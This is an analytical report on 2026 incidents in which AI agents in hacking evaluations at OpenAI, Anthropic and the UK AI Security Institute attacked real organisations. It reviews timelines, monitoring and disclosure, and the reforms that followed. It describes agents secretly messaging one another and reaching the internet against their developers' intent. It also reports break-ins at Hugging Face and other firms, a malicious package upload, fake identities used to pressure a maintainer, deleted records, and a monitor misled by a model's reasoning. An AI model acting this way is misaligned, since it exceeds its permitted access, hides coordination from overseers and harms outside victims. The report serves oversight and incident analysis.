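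If the evidence is in the logs, the developer should tell the victim within two days of the end of the run. The deadline for telling victims is the shortest because they can change passwords or disconnect a machine, and no overseer can do that for them. A full public account can wait longer, since early details might help criminals use the same security hole. If people outside the company are still in danger and the developer cannot identify them, it should issue a short public warning at once.

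Lawyers may object that warning a victim before anyone knows the facts invites a lawsuit. Lawmakers could bar courts from treating the warning as an admission, while leaving the company liable for what its agent did. Some warnings will be false alarms, and recipients will spend a few hours checking them.

Every report should give four times: when the first evidence appeared in the logs, when a person understood it, when someone with authority heard, and when the victim did. Suppose a company takes 60 days to recognize the evidence, three to escalate it and one to tell the victim. The company could truthfully say that it warned the victim within a day of deciding to, but the warning came 64 days after the first evidence. An overseer who sees only the last interval would praise the company's speed and miss the problem in its monitoring.

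## Applying the checks to the AI test incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each discovered that AI agents had acted against real companies or people during a hacking test. All three had lowered the models' safeguards for the tests and later published dated accounts. An assessor can use the dates to work out who could have stopped each test, who inspected it and when the victims found out.

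### OpenAI: the decisions around the break-in

OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. One was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other was a research model that the company never planned to release, and it did most of the damage. Both ran without the classifiers that screen requests in OpenAI's products. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but from May onwards some of them exchanged messages and reached the internet. The table is based on the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

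| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team noticed an agent exchanging messages, and cases of unauthorised internet access | Testing continued |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to agents in an ExploitGym test that were probing the internal network | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 to 7 July | After an internal software service crashed, responders found signs of an administrator-level break-in | They rebuilt the service, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
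| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | An alert about unusual activity linked to the same service | They began stopping the tests at 17:37 |

In May, one team at OpenAI saw the agents' messages, but the leaders who handled the crash in July did not know what the messages meant. This resembles the ignition-switch case at General Motors, where different departments each knew part of the explanation.

By contrast, the responders on 27 June had already traced the alert to the test. Their advice may have seemed reasonable, since a hacking test is bound to set off alarms, but the agents were probing the company's own network, which was not their assigned target. The break-in at Hugging Face happened two weeks later. To judge the responders fairly, an assessor would need to know how many similar alerts they had received that month, which OpenAI's report does not include.

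The restart on 7 July is harder to defend. The responders had repaired the fault they found, but OpenAI's leaders did not yet understand that the agents were cooperating. Three attempts to reach outside addresses failed on 6 July, which may have made the repair look sound but also showed that agents were still trying. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July. A rule requiring a written explanation of the cause, and approval from people outside the testing team, would at least have made somebody ask why the agents had attacked the service. OpenAI's report does not identify who approved the restart.

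On 9 July an agent broke into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. Two days later agents broke into Hugging Face, where they ran commands on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company said it had informed law enforcement but did not know which AI model was behind the attack. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

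On 19 July, five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first steps to stop the tests. At 14:43, agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets, including some belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Pausing the tests within an hour of the alert would have prevented this, but responders first had to work out which tests were responsible.

The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, compared findings with the company and told it that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible. OpenAI informed the public on 21 July. By 23 July staff reported that they had stopped all work using the research model's family of models, but they later found another version in light use and shut it down on 29 July. Before accepting that a test has stopped, an overseer should therefore ask for a list of every running copy of the model.

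In its technical report, OpenAI said that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, instead uses "should have", which fits the dates better, and acknowledges that weak escalation contributed to the incident.

### Anthropic: break-ins that nobody had noticed

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what followed. The search began on Thursday 23 July, and Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests that day. By Friday it had identified three cases, the earliest from April. On Monday it told Irregular, the firm that ran the test environments, and tried to contact the three affected organisations. It could reach only two, neither of which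 had noticed anything. Anthropic told the public on 30 July.

The most serious harm came when Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the test's fictional target and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of customer or business data. In the second case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen outside systems ran it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems. In the third, an internal research model broke into an unrelated company's systems and stopped after concluding that the company was real.

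Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open. This was a common-cause failure, since both organisations relied on the same false belief and nobody tested it.

The logs could also have revealed the problem months earlier. Anthropic had monitored some risky tests as they ran, but it generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. That spring it had moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but it later acknowledged that this effort had missed evaluations, especially those run by outsiders. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said that reading agents' logs "sounds like 101 of agent monitoring", according to Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026).

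Anthropic found the fourth case, a January run, in August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, using software to select 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search found all four known cases and no others as serious. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because a search that catches 80 per cent of such cases would still find all four known ones 41 per cent of the time (0.8⁴). Anthropic also found that one type of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. A Claude model reviewing other Claude models' transcripts could make the same mistake.

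Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, which had apparently believed that everything they attacked was part of the exercise. By September it thought it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs. Its researchers had restarted the models from various points in the recorded runs and changed the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous.

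The internal research model was one reason for Anthropic's "cautious optimism" in July, because it had stopped by itself. When researchers reran its case, it kept attacking on most attempts. The September account also states that Opus 4.7 deleted records, which the July notice did not mention.

Anthropic says its preliminary analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The expert panel on Chernobyl wrote its first account in a week and had to revise it. Anthropic was right to prioritize speed in warning the victims, but its diagnosis could have waited.

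### The UK institute: an overseer's own incident

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access and had the developers' classifiers switched off. It ran 122 tests with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations in 10 of these tests, between 25 and 28 July. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented identities to pressure its volunteer maintainer, who refused. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

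On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. The team running the test began reading the agent's records within minutes and had ended every run within an hour. Later that day AISI cut off all access to the models it had been testing and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre, according to Pinsent Masons, a law firm. AISI responded much faster than OpenAI had on 19 July, which suggests that the people on duty knew they were allowed to stop the tests.

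Recognition was slower. General security monitoring caught the agents only after they had been acting for up to three days, and AISI was not monitoring the test itself. AISI says it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. This resembles the shuttle managers' growing acceptance of damaged seals.

According to AISI's figures, Mythos 5 took unauthorised action in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent), GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3 per cent), and the other five models in none of their combined 44. These numbers are small, and a difference in the tasks could explain part of the gap, but the results would justify extra precautions for Mythos 5.

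Anthropic may also have missed a chance to warn other testers. It identified the Mythos 5 case on 24 July, the day before AISI's agents began to act. On 27 July it told Irregular and the affected organisations, but its account does not mention a warning to others testing the same model. A warning on 24 July might have led AISI to pause its tests or watch them more closely, or it might have made no difference, because AISI had already had three days to react to OpenAI's announcement. But such a warning would take almost no effort, and a developer knows exactly who has access to its unreleased models and to versions without classifiers.

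Meta also said its models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and Google later confirmed a similar incident. An assessor should ask both companies for the same dates as for the other three.

### How long each stage took

The table shows the number of days from the first event to each later stage. "Stop" is the day the organisation halted its tests. The Hugging Face attack had ended six days before that, and the runs in Anthropic's cases had finished long before.

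| Incident | First event | Recognition | Stop | Victim told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from the unauthorised internet access in May | 26 May | A few days at most for one team; 55 days to link agents to the break-in | 54 days | 55 days | 56 days |
| OpenAI, from the Hugging Face break-in | 11 July | 9 days | 8 days | 9 days | 10 days |
| Anthropic, earliest of the first three cases | April | 85 to 114 days | 84 to 113 days | 88 to 117 days | 91 to 120 days |
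| Anthropic, fourth case | January | 6 to 8 months | About 6 months | By September | About 8 months |
| AISI | 25 July | 3 days | 3 days | Within 10 days | 10 days |

OpenAI has two rows because the starting point matters. The first row counts 56 days from 26 May, 54 of them before the alert on 19 July. It starts there because outsiders were already involved, although OpenAI has found no link between that day's events and the later break-in. Agents had created files on Hugging Face using login credentials that strangers had accidentally exposed online. If OpenAI had told Hugging Face at the time, Hugging Face could have looked for other exposed credentials. In July agents found 14 more and used some of them in the attack.

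A reporting deadline that starts at discovery would have made almost no difference. OpenAI disclosed its incident publicly on 21 July, two days before New York's 72-hour deadline would have expired if counted from 20 July. Anthropic contacted the victims three days after identifying the cases, a period that included a weekend, so a 24-hour deadline would have shortened a delay of about three months by two days.

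A duty to report near misses might have helped more. If the 27 June alert had triggered the seven-day reporting deadline in Representative Moran's bill, OpenAI would have had to report by 4 July, a week before the break-in. But the report would have gone to the Commerce Secretary, not to Hugging Face, and OpenAI could have argued that the test was designed to bring out hacking.

Reading the logs promptly would have saved far more time. OpenAI says its current monitoring system, which reads the reasoning a model writes out as it works, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but OpenAI refined its monitoring by studying this incident, so the result is weaker evidence that the system would catch a different kind of incident.

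### Which of the three failures the record shows

All three organisations told people late, but not all for the same reason. OpenAI's main problem was escalation, because staff had seen warning signs that did not lead to a halt. Anthropic's main problem was recognition, since nobody had read the relevant records. AISI had the same problem for three days.

The incidents only partly fit the second failure, an inspector who depends on the party inspected. No outside inspector was watching these tests, but dependence became a problem in the investigations afterwards. OpenAI excluded its own response from the review by METR and Redwood Research, so the only account of the decisions of 27 June and 7 July is the company's own. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI also left out the exact instructions it had given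 the agents. AISI, which is supposed to check developers' models, investigated its own incident. It plans to have METR review the incident too, but they were still agreeing on the scope when AISI published its account.

These accounts do not show whether one person could switch off a safeguard alone. All three organisations removed the classifiers deliberately, which AISI described as common practice, but none of the organisations says who approved the settings or how many people had to agree. An assessor should leave that entry in the register blank and ask for the approvers' names.

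The accounts show that the organisations lowered one safeguard without strengthening another. OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of many models in training and of most of its internal coding agents, but it had not extended this monitoring to the ExploitGym tests. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a critical post on the Alignment Forum, notes that on 20 July the company announced it had tested new safeguards and restored limited internal access to models that work for long periods. The next day it disclosed that its deployment safeguards had been off during the hacking test. Approval to use a model with safeguards on is not evidence that it is safe to use with them off.

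Another likely cause of the incidents, separate from the three institutional failures, is that many of the agents faced tasks they could not complete by permitted means. No model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the other 700. This is better evidence than accident reports usually provide, because it includes the tasks that caused no trouble. AISI found that a mistake in its instructions had led some agents to believe that the exercise had no permitted solution, although others misbehaved even with correct instructions. In at least two of Anthropic's cases, the agent turned to real systems after failing to reach its fictional target.

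OpenAI could have reduced this risk beforehand, because ExploitGym's creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible. Leaving out the 198 unsolved tasks would have made the test less useful for detecting new abilities. A less drastic option would have been to limit how long agents could spend on those tasks, since agents given more reasoning effort were more likely to join the message board.

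### What the organisations changed

OpenAI's most specific reform is a 30-minute pause rule. The company aims for its monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the safety, security and research staff cannot establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building software to end a test if nobody answers.

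The rule rightly puts the burden of proof on those who want a test to continue. On 27 June, responders knew that the alert was genuine but let the test continue. The new rule would have required them to pause it if OpenAI had classed the alert as one of the most serious. On 19 July, a pause within an hour would have stopped the test before the agents read the stored secrets.

Half an hour can still be too long. On 11 July, agents obtained the first confidential data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC and posted working credentials on their message board 26 minutes later. The rule would have helped there only if an earlier alert had stopped the test. That is a good reason to let software end a run before people review it, as Anthropic now does. Its new classifier blocks attempts to escape the test environment before they take effect, ends the task and alerts a person. In Anthropic's tests,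 its live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in its incidents.

OpenAI also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run, approve restarting it and decide about notifying victims, which suggests that this had been unclear. Its August report did not name the people or posts, or cover who may lower a safeguard. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, one part of the monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing a training run needs. Because of this expense, an overseer should check each year that the company is still paying for the monitoring.

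OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks, kept its largest planned training run on hold, and suspended many other projects until they met stricter security standards, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). But the company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports. It had also judged that another unreleased model, Astra, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, the level at which its own safety policy required a pause. The pause is therefore some evidence that a written threshold can work, though the company decided when its model had reached the threshold and when the pause should end.

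Anthropic paused hacking tests of unreleased models by outside organisations, and briefly paused its own. It resumed both once new protections were in place. Besides isolating each test and monitoring it live, evaluators should now check that every task has a solution. Anthropic also wants them to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). Agents can break instructions, but this wording avoids misleading them with false claims about their environment.

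AISI used to give agents internet access by default in this kind of test, but now requires a specific reason. It is adding finer control over which outside systems agents can reach, and a monitor that can block actions during a run. It is also checking past tests for similar behaviour that its staff may have missed. Because AISI inspects developers' models, it has a particular reason to publish what it finds.

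### Official investigations in Europe and the United States

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the European Commission's AI Office sent its October requests for information because it judged the documents volunteered by OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the Commission also wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, whether any had affected European companies and how each developer had changed its risk assessments. The Commission received the replies on 24 November, 126 days after OpenAI's announcement.

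On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing anonymous sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the replies. The sources thought the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If so, the Commission could examine decisions made before the break-ins, such as OpenAI's restart on 7 July, as well as how quickly the companies reported the break-ins. The companies could object that the AI Act exempts research.

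Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in late August in an investigation of the Hugging Face incident, according to Axios. Other state attorneys general asked the company to preserve its documents. A subpoena can obtain records that OpenAI left out of its own report, such as the messages between staff on 27 June. But an attorney general looks for violations of the law, and may never publish an account of the causes if the case ends in a settlement.

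The federal testing centre has the technical staff to investigate causes but cannot compel companies to cooperate. The White House accord and California's recommendations for stronger AI rules, both published in the autumn, concern future conduct and are not inquiries into the summer's incidents. Until an official body obtains the records, outsiders must rely mainly on the developers' accounts of who let the tests continue.
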